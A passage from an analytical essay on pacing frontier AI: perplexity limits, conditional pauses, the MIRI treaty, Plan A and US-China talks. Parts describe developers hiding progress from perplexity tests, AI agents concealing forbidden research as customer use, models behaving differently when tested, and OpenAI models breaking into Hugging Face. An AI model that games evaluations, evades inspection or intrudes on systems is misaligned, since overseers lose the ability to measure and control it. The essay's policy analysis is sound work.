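But the curve does not show that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. If a company's researchers found improvements worth 0.05 every year, but the company failed to train a big model for two years, its published curve would stay flat for those two years and then drop by 0.10 at once, even though its research never sped up.

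Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that Brockman described the model OpenAI finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. gw isn't certain of this, but argues that it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out. That seems fair, though AI-led research could also have contributed, and the curve cannot separate the two.

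The curve also misses accelerations that come from later training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that is still active, discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the index in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The models' log-perplexity hardly changed in that period, so a rival tracking only perplexity would have seen almost no progress.

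The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's perplexity curve bent sharply but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from long reasoning could then match one that predicts text better but gains less from it.

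### Whether different companies' scores are comparable

A shared limit requires scores that are comparable across companies, and OpenAI's are not yet. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, so rivals can't run the same test unless OpenAI gives them the code. The fall in the scores might also partly reflect a greater emphasis on programming in recent training data.

The second worry may be exaggerated. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models using code, web pages and miscellaneous text. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the results. Together, perplexity and release date predicted the models' ECI scores well.

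Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, were less willing to rely on perplexity. They thought that loss on one fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they trained small models on data collections from different years and compared them using benchmark questions. Perplexity may well be good enough to distinguish weak models from strong ones but too crude to rank two close competitors, which would matter a great deal to a developer just short of a limit.

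Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokeniser treats "slowdown" as a single token, and its model gives the word a probability of 1/4. Another company's tokeniser splits it into "slow" and "down", and its model gives each part 1/2. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models appear much closer to any limit. Testers can easily fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models in the example the same score.

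### How a developer could get round the limit

Contamination, where test text leaks into the training data, usually makes a model look better than it is, which is a disadvantage under a perplexity limit. If a model with a true score of 0.74 had memorised 5% of the test text perfectly, its score would fall to about 0.70, and its developer might have to stop unnecessarily. Developers would therefore have an incentive to keep the test text out of their training data, which they do not always have with benchmarks. Fresh text that a tester kept secret until the day of the test would mostly solve the problem.

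Developers would be tempted to make their models look worse. Ivanov observes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A developer could also use a much subtler change, such as altering a model so that it gives one common token, which makes up a thousandth of the text, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ instead of 1/2. This would add about 0.07 to the model's log-perplexity, enough to hide about five months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, and the developer could undo it after the test. A tester would notice the change immediately if given the loss on each token, but not if given only the average.

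Even when developers report perplexity honestly, the more accurate model does not always get the better score, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose two models each make four predictions between two options. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 three times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong. The second gives the right answer 0.52 every time and gets all four right. The first still has the better (lower) perplexity, 1.84 against 1.92.

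The most serious weakness is that a developer can keep improving a model after pretraining, and no perplexity limit would detect those gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These appear to be ECI scores. If so, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 16.6 points a year.

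Ivanov estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year among the open-weight models, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity limit would slow progress by half at most. The effect could easily be smaller, because developers facing a limit would move people and chips to the kinds of training it didn't cover.

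Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data but doubts that loss could support a limit without other measures. Lorica describes two of the objections to such a limit, that it would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The first objection is particularly awkward for OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face after extensive reinforcement learning.

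### Perplexity compared with tests of what AI can do

Task-based measures, such as METR's time horizons, capture the finished system, including what it learned in later training. They also relate more directly to danger. A regulator can explain why a model that can break into a power station needs better safeguards, but would struggle to explain why a measurement of 0.70 is dangerous and one of 0.71 is not.

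Perplexity has practical advantages, though. A developer can measure it with little compute during pretraining, months before it has a finished model to test. It also remains useful after models can answer even a benchmark's hardest questions. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, but it's harder to see how a model that has learned only to predict text would do this.

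Perplexity is of little use for the limits in Altman and Brockman's post. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, even models that were very bad at most jobs, so a limit relative to human ability needs tests that people can also take. The testers would have to decide whether those people may use AI. If so, human scores will rise with each new model, and so will the limit.

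Since either type of measure can miss an acceleration that the other detects, it makes sense to use both and have developers stop when either reaches its limit, though this would cause more false alarms than using one alone. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for both. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity a natural metric for many possible ways of pacing AI.

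### Whether a shared limit reduces what rivals must know

A fixed limit has a large advantage over promises that depend on who is ahead because it still applies in a close race. If two developers are level, OpenAI's charter gives neither a clear reason to step aside, and Anthropic has no lead that would oblige it to delay. Under a shared limit, both would have to stop at the same point. A careless rival also could not lower the standard for everyone else, as it can under a marginal-risk clause.

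Each developer would also need less information about the others. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the best models of developers A, B and C score 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80. A can work out what it must do without knowing the other two scores. Even if A is willing to stop only when the others will, it needs to know only whether each of them has passed 0.70 without reaching the safety milestone. An embedded evaluator could report that without revealing the scores. This would protect trade secrets and keep B from learning exactly how close it is to A, knowledge that in some models of AI races encourages both to take more risks.

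A common limit would make inspectors' job easier in one respect, because every developer would have the same reason to lie, which is to seem further from the limit than it is. Under OpenAI's charter, a project might gain by seeming close to AGI, while under Anthropic's policy a rival might gain by seeming far behind.

That lie is harder to expose, because B can show testers a model at 0.75 while hiding a better one. Under a shared limit, evaluators would therefore have to determine whether each developer has shown its best model, instead of who is ahead. This is still an improvement because they would not have to compare one company's research with another's, but they would need just as much access.

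Someone must also keep the test text secret, run the same software everywhere and settle disputes. Developers could take turns testing one another, but each would then learn its rivals' scores and might be suspected of bias, so a neutral body would be better. OpenAI already works with the Appia Foundation, whose task, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, is to make safety practices work across organisations and jurisdictions. A body that writes standards would still need staff and access to check that companies meet them.

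The leader also has reason to hesitate because it would lose its lead while it waited. If all three developers improve at OpenAI's recent rate, A reaches 0.70 in about seven weeks, B in about four months and C in under eight months. If the safety milestone takes a year, A will spend most of that year waiting while B and C catch up, and all three will then resume from the same level. Developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race like this. A might accept the risk if it were sure that B and C would stop when they caught up, and it would want that assurance before it started to wait.

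## Proposals to pause only if everyone pauses

In a conditional pause, each party halts some kind of AI development only if the other relevant parties halt too. Everyone would stop at once, so the leader wouldn't have to wait while its rivals caught up, as it would if it stopped at a shared limit. The parties would need to know whether every relevant developer had stopped, including those in countries that don't welcome foreign inspectors, but they wouldn't need to work out who was ahead or whose safeguards were better.

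The simplest proposal for a conditional pause is a chief executive's statement about what the company would do if its rivals stopped, and the most elaborate are draft treaties with inspectors and penalties. Some campaigners attach conditions to the end of a pause instead of its start. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

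### What company leaders and protesters have said

In 2023, Demis Hassabis refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and asked who would have monitored the pause. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because if chips kept improving for ten years while AI research stopped, a gifted programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre when the pause ended.

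At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a newsletter by Robert Wright quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). This answer fits his first objection to the 2023 letter, since everyone would be pausing, but not his worry about chips, unless he had a short pause in mind. Hassabis was saying what he would advocate, not promising that Google DeepMind would stop, and Google's parent company would presumably have a say in that decision.

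By July he had a more specific plan. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he wanted developers to share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. The plan would define what triggers an American slowdown and who decides whether that trigger has been met, though it would not cover China.

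Other leaders have been vaguer. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios.

Protesters have tried to get a firmer commitment. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. In March 2026, marchers in San Francisco took a similar request to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, made a much larger demand. He wanted the company to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did.

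### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and more than 1,300 within a week. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces it in full.

The letter says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which creates a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society may therefore need the option to slow development to gain time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools to slow all frontier development don't exist. The signatories want the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the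 frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. By one count on the day of publication, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

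The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, so, as Mowshowitz points out, people could sign it whether or not they thought the time for a slowdown had come. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either preventing human extinction or stopping today's models from hacking companies.

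Soares is right that the wording is ambiguous, but the request is fairly precise, and it addresses Hassabis's 2023 objection that nobody could have monitored a pause. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness about frontier training, internal use of models and the pace of progress within the United States. He added that solving an international race would also require verifiable coordination.

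### Why the promise is cheap without a verifier

A chief executive who promises to stop if everyone stops gives up very little while nobody can confirm that everyone has. Suppose stopping would cost a company $20 billion, and its chief executive thinks there is a 0.1% chance that anyone will confirm that all its rivals have stopped. The expected cost of the promise is $20 million, which a large company might be willing to pay for the good publicity. If governments created a capable inspectorate and the chance rose to 20%, the expected cost would be $4 billion, and a chief executive who repeated the promise would be showing much more conviction.

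The promise is still worth having because, if every leading company has publicly said it would join a universal pause, none can easily tell a government that it was never willing. But loose wording lets even sincere companies avoid pausing. The terms in the right-hand column of this table are invented examples.

| Missing term | What can go wrong without it | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
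| Named parties | A company can always find one more rival that hasn't stopped | Seven named companies, plus any other that trains a model above an agreed size |
| Start date | Each company waits for the others to stop first | All stop on 1 March if all have signed by 1 February |
| Verifier | Any doubt about a rival is a reason to continue | Inspectors report on every party every two weeks |
| Rule for breaches | A small violation ends the pause, or a large one has no consequence | The others may resume 30 days after inspectors confirm a serious breach |

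If a pause requires every named party to join, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its supporters built a monitoring network anyway, which has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could similarly learn to verify an AI pause before anyone agreed to one, which is roughly what the employee letter asks for.

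### A draft treaty to halt the most capable AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose terms for a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The two countries would sit on an executive council, where either could veto a decision. A technical body would run the inspections, and each country could also gather its own intelligence.

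As a first step, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

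Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The executive council could limit annual production, which would partly address Hassabis's worry about how many powerful chips would exist when a pause ended.

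The treaty would then control what people did with the chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Some models from 2025 would have exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

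| What inspectors would watch | How they would do it | Gap that Scher and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Sales records, power use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers | Clusters of about 1,000 chips might escape notice, and those below 100 could be quite hard to find |
| New chips | Tracking from factory to data centre | China has an emerging supply chain of its own |
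| Data centres | Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and repeating some of the declared work | Secure monitoring built into chips could take two to five years to develop |
| Training runs | Limits on size, approved techniques and checks on site | Nobody knows what size of run is dangerous |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | A major discovery could come with little warning |

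If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could eventually take stronger action to disrupt its AI project. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would reduce America's lead, could expose sensitive information and has no political support yet. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

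The gap in finding small clusters is serious because the treaty's limit is so low. At a realistic but optimistic speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, and intelligence services can probably find a data centre that size. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 130 H100s for the same period, and detection becomes difficult at around that size. A cheat could therefore break the limit without being noticed, although the resulting model would be far behind today's best.

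### How Plan A differs

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay, has a different international proposal. Its *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*A short summary of AI 2040* describes Plan A as similar to an arms control treaty, except that it would slow the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continued. The two countries would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself ever faster. Even under this plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that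 its members are "not exactly de-growthers".

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint system of AI regulation as the plan's central mechanism. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* reads the AI 2040 scenario as an argument for a treaty on computing power rather than voluntary promises from companies. Both plans therefore depend heavily on knowing where the chips are and how people use them.

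| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until experts can build it safely | Slow progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
| Chips and data centres | Register large clusters and inspect how people use them | Control computing power under joint regulation |
| Training runs | Ban large ones and supervise medium ones | Allow progress but prevent a runaway |
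| Research | Ban work that advances general AI or undermines inspections | Continue work on alignment and control |

Plan A's flexibility would make its inspectors' job harder. Under MIRI's treaty, an unauthorised run above 10²⁴ operations would be a breach. But development would continue under Plan A, so inspectors would presumably have to distinguish acceptable progress from the start of runaway development.

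Lifland also favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge whether a model was safe, but they would need to see how each company divided its chips between research and serving customers. Lifland treats MIRI's treaty, under the name Plan S, as another deal the two countries could try to negotiate.

### Why research is harder to stop than training

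A large training run occupies thousands of fast, closely connected chips for weeks. Inspectors can look for the chips, the power they use and the traffic between them. They can also make such a run impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, developers can still use a finished model over slow connections, but they can't train a large one that way. Under a complete halt, any large run is a violation, so inspectors don't need very precise measurements.

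A limit on the speed of research is much harder to check than a full pause because some research is still allowed. Inspectors would have to measure how fast the research was going and work out what would have happened without the limit. Even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR could only estimate that the company's research was moving at between 1.3 and 3 times its normal pace. If a treaty limited developers to twice the normal pace, inspectors could not tell from that estimate whether Anthropic had complied.

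Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing power. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After five years of such progress, it could reach the same capability in about ten months. If AI-led research tripled the pace, so that algorithms improved 27-fold a year, those five years of progress would take 20 months. The calculation assumes that improvements found on large clusters work equally well on small ones, so it may overstate what a cheater could do.

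This is why MIRI's treaty would also ban much AI research. Verifying the ban would be intrusive but possible as long as people did the research, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and any of them might report a secret project.

AI agents that can do research remove that advantage. A company could run thousands of them on registered chips, where they would appear to be serving customers, and have them look for better training methods. It could test their ideas in training runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval. The treaty would forbid this research, but to an inspector watching the power meters and network cables, it would look like ordinary use of an existing model. The inspector could find the breach only by examining what the agents were doing, which would also expose customers' private work.

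Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem in November 2025 and argued for stopping before AI could substantially automate its own development, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. Less than a year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research. A halt to large training runs could still slow AI considerably, since many improvements must be tested in large experiments. But the belief expressed in the draft that its methods would be sufficient "if implemented today" is much more doubtful now than when MIRI published it.

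### What the hotline and the proposed compact would reveal

The agreements that governments are discussing would show them much less about each other's progress. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026, in talks that did not cover chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi then ended their summit without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says AI.

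The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok explain in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American computers, a quick call could stop Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel would carry only what a government knew and chose to report. A month without reports could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed an incident, or that one side was hiding one. Even if both governments reported incidents honestly, the channel would not reveal a training run that was going smoothly.

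Britain has made a broader proposal for its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted common standards to ensure transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports. If countries shared the results of those checks, they could learn about the safeguards on one another's models, which they could not do through the hotline.

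The compact would not necessarily show how fast anyone was advancing. When Burnham discussed it with MPs on 30 November, he quoted a letter from the UK AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The compact's three announced elements would address that concern only if the independent checks covered research inside companies.

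Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). An agreement to pause could rely on existing bodies such as the UK institute, but these bodies have no right to inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing.

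### The dispute over pausing and pacing

Amodei wants to slow AI down but thinks pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". In November, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks the case for slowing down is new. He argues that extra time in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

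The AI Futures Project thinks this is much too little time. Lifland writes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown the group wants, so the United States would probably need an international deal.

The length of the lead is also a problem for Amodei's position. Delaying critical capabilities by a year or two would use up the lead, which he puts at six to 12 months, unless China slowed too or export controls held it back. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the export controls. But his objection to a pause, that authoritarian states must not get there first, also applies to a long American slowdown.

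Lifland's group would also reverse the usual order of a conditional pause. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This avoids the deadlock in which everyone waits for someone else to stop first, but it puts the negotiators under great time pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

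The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1961, still without a treaty, the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a large series of tests. But in June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the three countries signed a treaty less than two months later. They agreed quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A similarly quick AI treaty would probably ban large training runs but not AI-led research, although that research is the main reason Amodei and the AI Futures Project want more time.
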